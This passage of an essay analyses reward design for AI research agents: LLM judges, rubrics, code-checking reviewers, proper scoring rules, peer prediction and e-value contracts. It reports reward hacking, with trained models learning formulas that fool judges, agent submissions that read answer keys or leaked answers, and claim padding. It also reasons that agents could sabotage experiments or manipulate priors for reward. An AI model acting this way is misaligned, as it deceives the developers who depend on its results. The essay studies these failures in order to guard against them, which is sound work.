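A panel of judges can still approve many wrong answers. Zhou required unanimous approval from three models by different companies, and the panel approved 55% of the trained model's wrong answers in the best of three runs. The judges all responded to how plausible an answer looked, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers approved by a larger judge, which had taken no part in the training, from 56% to 85%.

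The judge approved far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading. When it was only told to recompute the answer, it still approved 72% of wrong answers, but committing to an answer first cut this to about 1%. When the training reward came from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers, though the model didn't become more accurate.

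The remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding task, it helped the larger judges only partly and made the smallest one worse, because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. For an open research question, no judge has an answer to commit to. A judge could perhaps state which experiments and results would support the claim before reading what the agent found, much as reviewers of registered reports do. Zhou leaves this kind of extension to future work.

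Overoptimisation also doesn't always happen. When Zhou repeated the training with Google's Gemma model, the judge's scores inflated in three runs and didn't change in the other two. There was no overoptimisation on a test of factual questions that the model already answered well.

#### Judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and used those judges to train other models.

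Models trained with judges that scored straight away showed ordinary overoptimisation, in which the judge's scores kept rising while the gold standard's fell. Giving these judges rubrics written by the gold-standard model didn't fix this. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, since models trained with them also scored very well with the gold standard.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the best-scoring models had learned a formula for producing unhelpful responses that LLM judges rated highly. GPT-4.1 also rated these responses highly, although it had played no part in the training. On a public test of creative writing, one small model using the formula beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A developer who had checked the reward against a second, stronger judge would have concluded that training was going well.

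The two kinds of trained judge performed similarly on the usual test of agreement with the gold standard. The AI Scientist's reviewer was validated with this kind of test, so its 65% result is weak evidence of what would happen to an agent trained on its scores.

### Citations and rubrics as rewards

Some developers have tried to base the reward on something broader than one judge's opinion. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a judge on about 700,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to pick the one with more citations. It then used that judge to train a model to propose research ideas, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. Citations reflect the choices of many scientists over several years, so they are harder to sway than a single review. But the reward comes from a model's prediction of citations rather than from actual citations, which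 brings back the problem of training against a judge.

Citations are also a poor guide to truth. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2021 that, across three large replication projects, papers that failed to replicate were cited about 16 more times a year than papers that replicated. They suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results.

A rubric breaks a judgment into specific requirements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues used a language model to extract a research goal and a list of requirements from each of many published papers. They then trained a model to write research plans for these goals. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against the list for its goal, and these grades served as the reward. Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of machine-learning goals. This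 is encouraging because the experts' judgments were not part of the reward, but the experts were rating plans that nobody had carried out.

Even a reward based on individually checked statements can encourage padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a method that rewards a model for claims that a source supports. The model learned to add supported but irrelevant claims because each one increased its reward. An agent could pad a paper in the same way if a rubric gave credit for every limitation discussed or baseline mentioned.

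### Reviewers that run the code

The most favourable evidence for AI reviewers comes from a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall on the society of 936 agents. It compares reviewers that only read papers with reviewers that also check the code, and Maier summarises the results.

The agents' journal gave its text-only referees 16 drafts with a known flaw and 16 corrected versions. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, so the objection had some basis. But a reward that deducted points for each objection would have penalized an agent that admitted a weakness about as much as one that hid it. In a separate sanity check, all 21 set-ups of text-only judges failed to handle text with its words scrambled.

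When the referees stopped working because of a lapse in credit, the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting submissions instead and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

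Text-only review can also be combined with running code. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The text-only reviews were therefore a good way to decide what to test, but a major criticism was not a reliable verdict without the test.

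These agents worked in unusually favourable conditions. Most of their experiments used small language models, so anyone could rerun them, and a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. A reviewer of a chemistry paper, by contrast, can rerun the analysis but not the reaction. Many of the agents also ran on the same few families of models and shared those models' blind spots.

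Even here, the agents were much better at checking numbers than at judging what they meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented it as proof that no effect existed, when the study might have been too small to detect one. Rerunning the code would reproduce those results exactly but would not correct the misinterpretation.

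## Paying for forecasts when the truth comes late or never

Reviewers judge a claim before anyone knows whether it is true, so an agent can learn to please them without being right. Developers can instead ask the agent to forecast the probability that its claim is true, and base the reward on the forecast's accuracy. The right reward rule depends on what they will eventually learn. Some claims take years to settle, such as those tested in a five-year drug trial. Sometimes replicators can test only a sample of the claims. Other claims will never be settled, so the developer can only compare one agent's answer with another's.

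### When every verdict comes late

Suppose an agent thinks its claim has a 60% chance of being true. It reports a probability q, and the developer later awards it q points if the claim is true and 1 − q if it is false. The agent does best by claiming to be certain, because a report of 1 earns 0.6 points on average, while the honest report of 0.6 earns 0.52.

A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Under such a rule, forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting their real belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. Brier's rule penalizes the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. For a forecast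 of q, the logarithmic rule gives a score of log q if the claim is true and log(1 − q) if it is false. Both are strictly proper. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the zero-one score as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, so forecasts of 0.6 and 0.99 get the same score.

To see why honesty is best under the logarithmic rule, let p be the agent's real belief. Its expected pay is:

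p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Raising the report q slightly produces a gain proportional to p/q and a loss proportional to (1 − p)/(1 − q). The gain exceeds the loss only when q is below p, so the best report is q = p. A language model may not have a stable belief to report, but training on this rule favours reports that match how often its claims are true.

#### Paying for the improvement on a prior forecast

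The logarithmic rule alone pays best for certainties, so an agent could do well by predicting that water will boil. The developer can fix this by subtracting the score that an earlier forecast would have earned. Let π be the probability that the field gave the claim beforehand, taken for example from a panel of experts. The agent then earns:

log(q/π) if the claim is true, and log((1 − q)/(1 − π)) if it is false

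Subtracting the field's score doesn't change which report is best, because the agent's report has no effect on π. The table gives the expected reward in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| What the agent knows | Field's forecast π | Agent's honest forecast q | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the field's view | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Good evidence for an unlikely claim | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
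| Good evidence against a popular claim | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| A little more about an obvious claim | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.025 |

In the second row, the agent gains log 6, or 1.79, if the claim is true and loses 0.81 if it is false. Exaggerating lowers its expected reward, to 0.44 if it reports 0.9 when its estimate is 0.6, and to −0.42 if it reports 0.99.

This payment rewards novelty and truth together. A true claim that everyone expected earns almost nothing, and a wild claim earns nothing on average unless the agent has information the field lacks. Excess truth has the same property, but here the agent must also state its confidence. The agent can earn as much by casting doubt on a widely believed claim as by supporting an unlikely one, so a null result can be worth reporting.

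The scheme also avoids the flaw in surprise bonuses, which rewarded hypotheses with a prior probability of 0.001 more than those with a prior of 0.5. Suppose an agent runs a test with power 0.8 and significance level 0.05, and reports its updated forecast whatever the result. Its average reward per test is 0.33 nats if the prior was 0.5, and 0.002 nats if the prior was 0.001.

Delay doesn't affect which report is best, but by the time a five-year trial ends, the developer will have replaced the agent several times. The verdict can still help train a successor if someone has kept the original forecast and the evidence behind it. Zitnik proposes that AI systems maintain a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it, which would serve this purpose. If the developer discounts late rewards by 20% a year, a claim that takes ten years to settle is worth only 11% of one that settles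 at once, and the agent will learn to prefer questions that settle quickly. Developers commonly avoid the wait by training on past experiments whose results are known, but this works only if the model hasn't seen those results in its training data.

### When auditors can check only a sample

Suppose a developer pays an agent an amount B for each claim at once, and auditors later test a random 10% of the claims. If a claim fails, the developer takes back B and charges a penalty P. Suppose also that false claims fail 95% of audits and true ones fail 20%. The expected pay is:

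false claim: B − 0.1 × 0.95 × (B + P)

true claim: B − 0.1 × 0.20 × (B + P)

False claims lose money once P exceeds about 9.5B. At that penalty, a true claim still earns 0.79B on average.

An agent rarely knows whether its claim is true. With P at 9.5B, false claims break even, so the agent would submit anything with some chance of being right. If the developer wants only claims that are more likely true than false, P has to be about 16.4B, and a true claim then earns 0.65B. If P is above 49B, even an agent certain of its claim would stay silent.

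The calculation assumes that the agent can't predict which claims auditors will pick, that the penalty can be imposed in full, and, most importantly, that the agent can't game the audit. If the agent learned to get half of its false claims past the auditors, each false claim would earn 0.47B on average at the original penalty. Rare penalties also make training erratic. In a batch of ten false claims, there is a 37% chance that none fails an audit and the agent receives the full reward for all ten.

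The failure rates of 95% and 20% require a good audit. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) simulated studies like those in SCORE, the large replication programme, and found that one original study and one replication together often contain too little information to decide whether an effect is real.

Audits with known error rates can still give the right incentive for forecasts. *Replication Markets* (2020), which describes a forecasting project within SCORE, used a surrogate scoring rule for this. Let T be the score a forecast would earn if the claim were known to be true, and F the score if it were known to be false. With the failure rates above, the agent receives:

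after a pass: (0.95 × T − 0.20 × F) ÷ 0.75

after a failure: (0.80 × F − 0.05 × T) ÷ 0.75

A true claim passes 80% of the time and scores exactly T on average, while a false claim averages F. The agent therefore has the same incentive to be honest as if the auditors were never wrong, although individual scores vary more.

#### A market that chose what to test

Sampling can also distort which claims forecasters bother with. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The team then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. Traders would have had no reason to trade on the 17 in the middle if none of those could be tested, so the team also repeated 2 of them, chosen at random. It scaled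 up payoffs by the inverse of the chance of selection, so a 2-in-17 chance meant paying 8.5 times as much.

Of the 12 experiments the market rated highest, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 it rated lowest. With so few experiments, the true gap could be much narrower, and the team calls the evidence suggestive. But the market worked with fewer than two thirds of the claims tested, and a developer could apply the same scaling to a much smaller sample.

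### When no verdict arrives

When there are no verdicts, agents can be paid for agreeing with each other, but this discourages them from reporting anything unusual. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) illustrates this with journal reviewers. Suppose 10% of papers have a fatal flaw, and each of two reviewers gets the right impression 80% of the time. Because flaws are rare, a reviewer who gets the impression that a paper is flawed expects the other to say "flawed" only 38% of the time. If the journal paid for agreement, this reviewer would do better to say "sound".

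Peer prediction instead pays a reviewer for how much their report helps to predict another reviewer's report. Before either reviewer reports, the chance that the other will say "flawed" is 26%. A report of "flawed" raises that chance to 38%, and a report of "sound" lowers it to 22%. The payment is the logarithm of the ratio of the updated probability to the original probability of what the other reviewer said.

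| | Other says "flawed" | Other says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says "flawed" | +0.39 | −0.18 |
| Reviewer says "sound" | −0.18 | +0.06 |

A reviewer who has seen a flaw now gains 0.037 on average by reporting it and loses 0.036 by hiding it, if the other reviewer is honest. The journal has to know all these probabilities, and the reviewers have to agree with them.

#### Prelec's truth serum

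*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduces a method that does not require knowing the probabilities. The method asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 agents say whether a famous result is an artefact, and 30 say yes. Those 30 each predict that 40% of the group will say yes, while the other 70 each predict 10%. The geometric mean of these predictions is 15.2%. "Yes" is about twice as common as that, so each agent who said yes scores log(0.30/0.152), or about 0.68. Each agent who said no scores about −0.13, because 70% gave that answer and the geometric mean of the predictions for it was about 80%. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

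Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An agent that has noticed signs of an artefact expects that some others have too, and that agents that missed the signs will underestimate how many noticed them. It therefore expects its honest answer to be more common than the group predicts, even if only a minority give that answer.

Prelec's proof assumes a very large group. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum as a training reward, cites a case with three respondents in which honesty isn't the best strategy. The score can also fall without limit when someone predicts a share of exactly 0 or 1, so the method has to keep predictions away from those values.

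#### Agreement on the same mistake

Peer prediction can work on language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) retrained an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, so that it preferred answers that helped a separate model predict other models' answers. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the separate model was about 60 times smaller. LLM judges did worse than chance when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The method's guarantee requires that the models share prior beliefs or that the pool of models be large and varied. But Qiu and colleagues planted the deception themselves, and a mistake that all the models learned from the same training data would be harder to remove.

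Such shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, including models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

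A shared mistake is easy to predict, so peer prediction rewards it. The truth serum can reward a minority that knows better, but if every agent has the same misconception, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

Agents can also coordinate on something irrelevant. In the journal example, two reviewers who always said "flawed" would each earn 0.39 per paper, about thirty times what they would earn by reporting honestly. The journal could stop this by updating its probabilities as reports came in, because an answer that never varies predicts nothing. But the reviewers could then base their reports on the number of typos. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that when such easily observed signals exist, no general method that uses only the reports can guarantee that honest reviewers earn the most. For discovery agents, such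 a signal might be whether the p-value is below 0.05.

They recommend a simpler scheme for cases where a trusted evaluator can check a few items. It pays agents for agreeing with the evaluator on those items and a flat amount for the rest. Adding peer prediction to the unchecked items increased the number of checks needed to guarantee honesty. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) is more favorable to peer prediction, because one expert verdict may cost much more than several ordinary reports. Still, a developer who can run even a few real tests should probably start with those.

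### Forecasting which findings will replicate

All these payments require forecasts that carry some information. The longest record comes from replication markets, in which a contract pays one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects with 103 findings. The markets used a logarithmic scoring rule, so a trader who moved the price from π to q earned an amount proportional to log(q/π) if the finding replicated. This is the payment for improvement described above, with π as the field's forecast.

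The markets predicted 73% of the replication outcomes correctly, and surveys of the same people predicted 66%. Both were too optimistic about replication. The average market price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but 49% did. A forecaster who is right 73% of the time, and equally confident each time, provides about 0.11 nats per finding, a third of what an even bet earned in the test above. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting it.

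SCORE collected forecasts on a larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports forecasts for 3,000 papers and checks their accuracy against 37 replications. Markets and surveys were right 73% of the time, and structured group discussions 68%. Most of the claims would never have a replication result, so the organisers needed a way to pay for survey forecasts without one. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* describes one SCORE survey that used a surrogate scoring rule to score forecasters against their peers.

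Simple formulas do about as well as the crowd. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* found that a rule based only on the original p-value was right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the market and 72% for the survey. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) found that predictive power, a calculated probability of replication, was better calibrated than market prices. A developer could use a formula like this as π, so that the agent would earn nothing for noticing that a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence.

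Automated forecasts have improved, but unevenly. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that SCORE's machine systems could not tell replicable claims from the rest. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, from the Center for Open Science, describes the public competition that followed. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier penalty of 0.25, which no team beat in the first round, all 15 beat in the second, and 8 of 15 beat in the third. The models could still rank claims in the third round, when 61% of those they rated highest replicated, against 29% of those they rated lowest. But their probabilities were too high, perhaps because the teams had learned from rounds in which more than half of the claims replicated, compared with 46% in this one. A reward based on these probabilities would have had the same error.

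### Forecasting experiments that nobody has run

Language models are better at forecasting machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs and ran them. They then showed five models each idea with its code and asked for the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, meaning they shared about half their variation. All the models underestimated large changes. Accuracy also varied by task. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

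Half of the ideas came from prompts that asked for a worse score, and telling these from the others is probably easier than ranking ideas that were all meant to help. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas, but they had no reward at stake.

Models forecast experimental results much better when they have records of past experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), these records raised the rank correlation between forecasts and results from 0.51 to 0.77. On one task, the weakest of 13 models with the records beat the strongest without them. Forecasting has improved quickly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a specially trained system picked the better of two research ideas only 64% of the time, though it still beat human experts.

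Results in the natural sciences are harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned recent studies in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions about their results. Models from around the start of 2026 answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they considered least predictable and 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence.

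A proper scoring rule reflects this difference in its penalties. Suppose two forecasters each get 20% of their answers right. The first gives every answer a 20% chance. The second gives four-fifths of its answers a 5% chance and the rest an 80% chance, and the answers in each group turn out to be right at those rates. The average Brier penalty is 0.16 for the first forecaster and 0.07 for the second. Newer models may be better at judging their own answers, and training on a scoring rule would push them to improve, but in biology or chemistry that training would need the slow results that forecasts were supposed to replace.

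### Easy questions and altered outcomes

An agent that chooses its own questions can earn rewards without finding much out. Rewarding improvement reduces the reward for obvious claims to nearly zero, but an agent can make many of them. In the earlier table, a near-certain claim earned 0.025 nats, so thirty of them earn as much as one good discovery. Subtracting 0.05 nats per claim would make the net reward for near-certain claims negative and reduce the discovery's reward only slightly.

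The agent can also look for patterns that the field's forecast misses. In Yang and Shi's main table of neural networks, one type of claim was true 27.5% of the time and the others 8.8%. If a panel had given every claim the average probability of 11%, an agent could have earned about 0.1 nats per claim by proposing only the likelier type, without any insight into particular claims. Yang and Shi, who knew all the answers, removed most of this advantage by adjusting the panel's estimates for the type of claim.

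A more serious problem arises when the agent can affect the result it forecasts. Suppose it runs an experiment that the field gives a 50% chance of success. If the agent honestly forecasts a 60% chance, it expects to earn 0.02 nats. If it ruins the experiment and forecasts a 1% chance, it earns 0.68 nats. Ruining an experiment is usually easier than making it succeed, so this reward would encourage the agent to sabotage its experiments.

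The agent could also manipulate π. It might p-hack a false claim until the panel gave it an 80% chance of being true, then forecast 5% and score 1.34 nats on average for debunking its own work. A scoring rule can't prevent this, because the agent's final forecast is honest. The developer would have to record the panel's forecast before the agent publishes anything about the claim, and base the reward only on results from experiments that the agent can't influence.

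## Paying according to the strength of evidence

A scoring rule can't reward a forecast until somebody learns whether the claim was true, but evidence arrives sooner. A developer can charge the agent for each test it runs and pay it according to how strong the resulting evidence is. With the right payments, an agent that knows its claim is false can't expect to profit from testing it.

### Matching the prize to the cost

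*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drug company that can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. A useless drug passes the trial 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to earn only $5 million from the $10 million trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects a profit of $40 million. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and every company running a trial, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

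Let C be the cost of the test, R the prize and α the false-positive rate. A company that knows its drug is useless expects to gain αR − C, so it has no reason to run the trial if

α × R ≤ C

For the billion-dollar drug, this means a false-positive rate of at most 1%. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) credits Aleksey Tetenov with tying the threshold to cost and benefit in 2016.

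Real regulators may make it profitable to test a placebo when approval is valuable enough. Bates and colleagues assume that the final trials cost $50 million. If the US Food and Drug Administration requires two significant trials, a placebo passes about once in 1,600 attempts, and testing one loses money even if approval is worth $10 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, a company testing a placebo would expect to gain $444 million at that approval value. The agency rarely accepts so little evidence, but it did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab when only one of two final trials was significant.

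An AI agent's tests are far cheaper. Suppose each analysis costs the agent $1 and a positive result earns $1,000. At the usual 5% threshold, the agent expects to gain $49 from every false claim it tests. To remove that gain, the threshold has to drop to 0.1% and the agent has to pay for every analysis. If it pays $1 once and runs 20 independent analyses at the 0.1% threshold, a false claim passes about 2% of the time, and the agent expects to gain almost $19.

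This threshold only deters agents that know their claims are false. An agent that thinks its claim has a 1% chance of being true would still test it. A stricter threshold limits the share of positive results that are false. To cover its costs, the agent needs a positive result in at least one test in 1,000. If the threshold is 0.0001, chance produces at most one false positive in 10,000 tests, so at most 10% of the agent's positive results will be false in the long run. In general, the limit is αR/C. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) proves a tighter limit and extends it to uncertain prizes and agents that dislike risk. Its model assumes that an agent tests a claim only if it believes the test is worthwhile. The long-run limit of αR/C doesn't need that assumption, since the developer can check whether the agent is losing money.

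### E-values

Under a fixed prize, a p-value of 0.0009 earns $1,000 and one of 0.0011 earns nothing. To pay more for stronger evidence without rewarding false claims, the developer needs a measure of evidence with a known average when there is no effect. One such measure is the e-value, which is never negative and has an average of at most 1 in that case.

The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Take the earlier example of a new training method that won 15 of 20 contested exam questions. The null hypothesis is that the method makes no difference, so it wins each question with a probability of 0.5. Before the test, the agent names an alternative, say a probability of 0.7. Each win is then 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely under the alternative as under the null hypothesis, and each loss is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. Multiplying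 these factors gives

1.4¹⁵ × 0.6⁵ ≈ 12.1

This total is an e-value because, if the method makes no difference, each question is equally likely to multiply it by 1.4 or 0.6, which averages 1. It is as if the agent bet $1 against the null hypothesis at fair odds and ended up with $12.10.

The agent has to name the 0.7 before seeing the data. If it waited and chose the best-fitting probability, 0.75, the result would be only slightly higher, at 13.7. But if it always chose this way, its results would average about 6.3 when there was no effect, instead of 1.

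An e-value of 20 or more occurs at most 5% of the time when there is no effect, because if it occurred more often, those cases alone would push the average above 1. By this standard, the e-value of 12.1 is not significant at the 5% level, although the p-value for the same data was 2.1%. Reaching significance often takes more data with e-values of this kind than with p-values.

E-values depend less than p-values on what the researcher planned. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give the example of a coin that lands heads in seven of eight tosses, ending with five heads in a row. If the plan was to toss it eight times, the p-value is 3.5%. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 7.8%. The likelihood ratio, which is an e-value here, is the same under both plans. This is useful if nobody knows when the agent meant to stop.

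### Contracts that pay in e-values

Bates and colleagues prove that e-values are the only basis for payment that makes it unprofitable to test claims known to be false. Suppose the agent pays C for a test that produces data Z, then receives a non-negative payment f(Z). Testing a known-false claim is unprofitable if f(Z) averages at most C whenever the null hypothesis is true. Then f(Z)/C is non-negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, which is the definition of an e-value. Conversely, multiplying any e-value by C gives a payment that averages at most C for a false claim. The fixed prize is a special case. It pays R with probability α, so f(Z)/C averages αR/C, which is at most 1 when αR ≤ C.

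With a charge of $1, the agent in the exam example receives $12.10. If its method made no difference, the average payment would be $1, which only covers the charge. If the method really wins 70% of contested questions, each question multiplies the payment by 1.16 on average, so the average payment over 20 questions is 1.16²⁰, or about $19.50. A few lucky runs account for much of that average. The median payment is about $5, and the agent loses money 23% of the time even though its claim is true, so the payment would be a noisy reward for training.

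Developers can also let the agent choose its own e-value before the test. Bates and colleagues show that if payments are capped at R, an agent that cares only about its average profit and knows the size of its effect will choose to be paid R if the data pass a test with a false-positive rate of C/R, and nothing otherwise. In the $1 example, this recreates the $1,000 prize at a threshold of 0.001. A developer who wants the agent to earn something for weaker evidence should therefore set the e-value in advance.

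### Letting the agent stop when it likes

Researchers often check their results as data come in and stop when the results look good, which makes ordinary p-values misleading. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contracts to this situation. The agent pays C once, collects data in rounds, and may stop after any round.

This works if the running evidence is an e-process, meaning that its average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis whatever stopping rule the agent uses. The product of 1.4s and 0.6s is an e-process. An agent with a false claim can't make it profitable by choosing when to stop, just as a gambler can't make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave. Chugg and colleagues prove that, if the developer pays only at the end, false claims are unprofitable under every stopping rule exactly when the payment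 divided by C is an e-process.

Sometimes the agent should be paid along the way, without having to return the money if the evidence later weakens. The developer can't simply pay out the highest value the evidence has reached, because that peak averages more than 1 even for a false claim. Chugg and colleagues instead set milestones. The agent receives r₁ when the evidence first reaches a₁, a further r₂ when it reaches a₂, and so on, subject to

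Σ rⱼ/aⱼ ≤ C

The rule is based on Ville's inequality, a theorem that the evidence for a false claim has a probability of at most 1/*a* of *ever* reaching level *a*. Suppose C is 1 and the agent receives 5 when the evidence reaches 10 and another 50 when it reaches 100.

| Milestone | Payment | Greatest chance that a false claim gets there | Greatest expected payment for a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
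| 10 | 5 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50 | 1% | 0.50 |

A false claim's expected payments add up to at most 1, which equals the charge, so it can at best break even on average. A claim that passes both milestones earns 55 for a charge of 1. In the exam example, a method that wins 70% of contested questions would typically reach the first milestone after about 28 questions and the second after about 56. The developer could raise the first payment to 10 and drop the second, which would reward the agent sooner but spend the whole budget on weaker evidence.

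Once the agent has paid, it has no reason to stop, because more data can only bring more milestones. If the developer covers the computing costs, the agent could therefore keep testing a false claim indefinitely. An automated laboratory would need the developer to set a stopping rule in advance, which the contract allows. Bates and colleagues' own sequential version allows a charge for each round but requires a fixed maximum number of rounds.

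### POPPER

The contracts require somebody to have already turned the claim into a statistical test. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that uses LLMs to do this for hypotheses written in ordinary language. One such hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use as a signal.

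An LLM agent first works out something measurable that should hold if the gene has no such role, and designs a test of it. A separate LLM judges whether this prediction really follows from the null hypothesis. Another agent then writes and runs the code, which returns a p-value p. POPPER converts this into an e-value using the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = ½, a p-value of 1 gives 0.5, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 for a false-positive rate of 10%. The name honours the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. But POPPER tries to refute the *null* hypothesis, so a successful refutation counts in favour of the agent's claim.

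For ZAP70, a test of physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1, which halved the evidence to 0.5. A test of whether the relevant genes are active in the same tissues gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third test failed to produce a p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.78, enough for acceptance. (The total implies that the failed test also halved the evidence.)

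POPPER accepts a false hypothesis with probability at most α if three assumptions hold. First, each prediction must follow from the null hypothesis. Second, each e-value must be valid given the data already used, so the agent can't choose a test by looking at the data the test will run on. Third, the decision to stop must depend only on the results so far. To satisfy the second assumption, POPPER shows the agent that designs the tests only descriptions of the datasets, such as column names.

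Huang, Jin and colleagues tested POPPER on published findings from six fields and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. The table shows how often each version accepted a false hypothesis; the target rate was 10%.

| Version | Six fields | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
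| No check that tests are relevant | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

The full POPPER system also accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. On the interleukin-2 task, nine computational biologists had similar error rates but took almost ten times as long. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses on that task, so the mathematical guarantee gave little protection when the LLM couldn't design and run valid tests.

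The relevance check matters because an irrelevant test can appear to give strong evidence for any hypothesis. Many genes are more active in some tissues than in others, so a test for such a difference would often give a tiny p-value whether or not the gene affects interleukin-2. POPPER's checker rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters. If the accumulated e-value became a training reward, an agent would learn to look for tests that passed the relevance check and nearly always gave significant results, which is another case of overoptimising against an LLM judge.

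The guarantee also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data, but an LLM has probably read papers about the public genetic databases that POPPER uses. It could propose a test because it remembers the result. Shuffling the columns in this experiment removed that advantage, so the error rates in the table don't measure how much it matters on real data.

### Controlling false discoveries over many hypotheses

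POPPER's 10% limit applies to each false hypothesis separately. As with any significance threshold, most accepted hypotheses could still be false if few of the tested hypotheses were true. A developer who wants a reliable list of findings should instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

Classical methods for this need all the p-values at once, whereas an agent tests hypotheses one after another. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, builds an agent framework around LORD, a method that treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of the budget, and each discovery earns some back. The threshold for test t is

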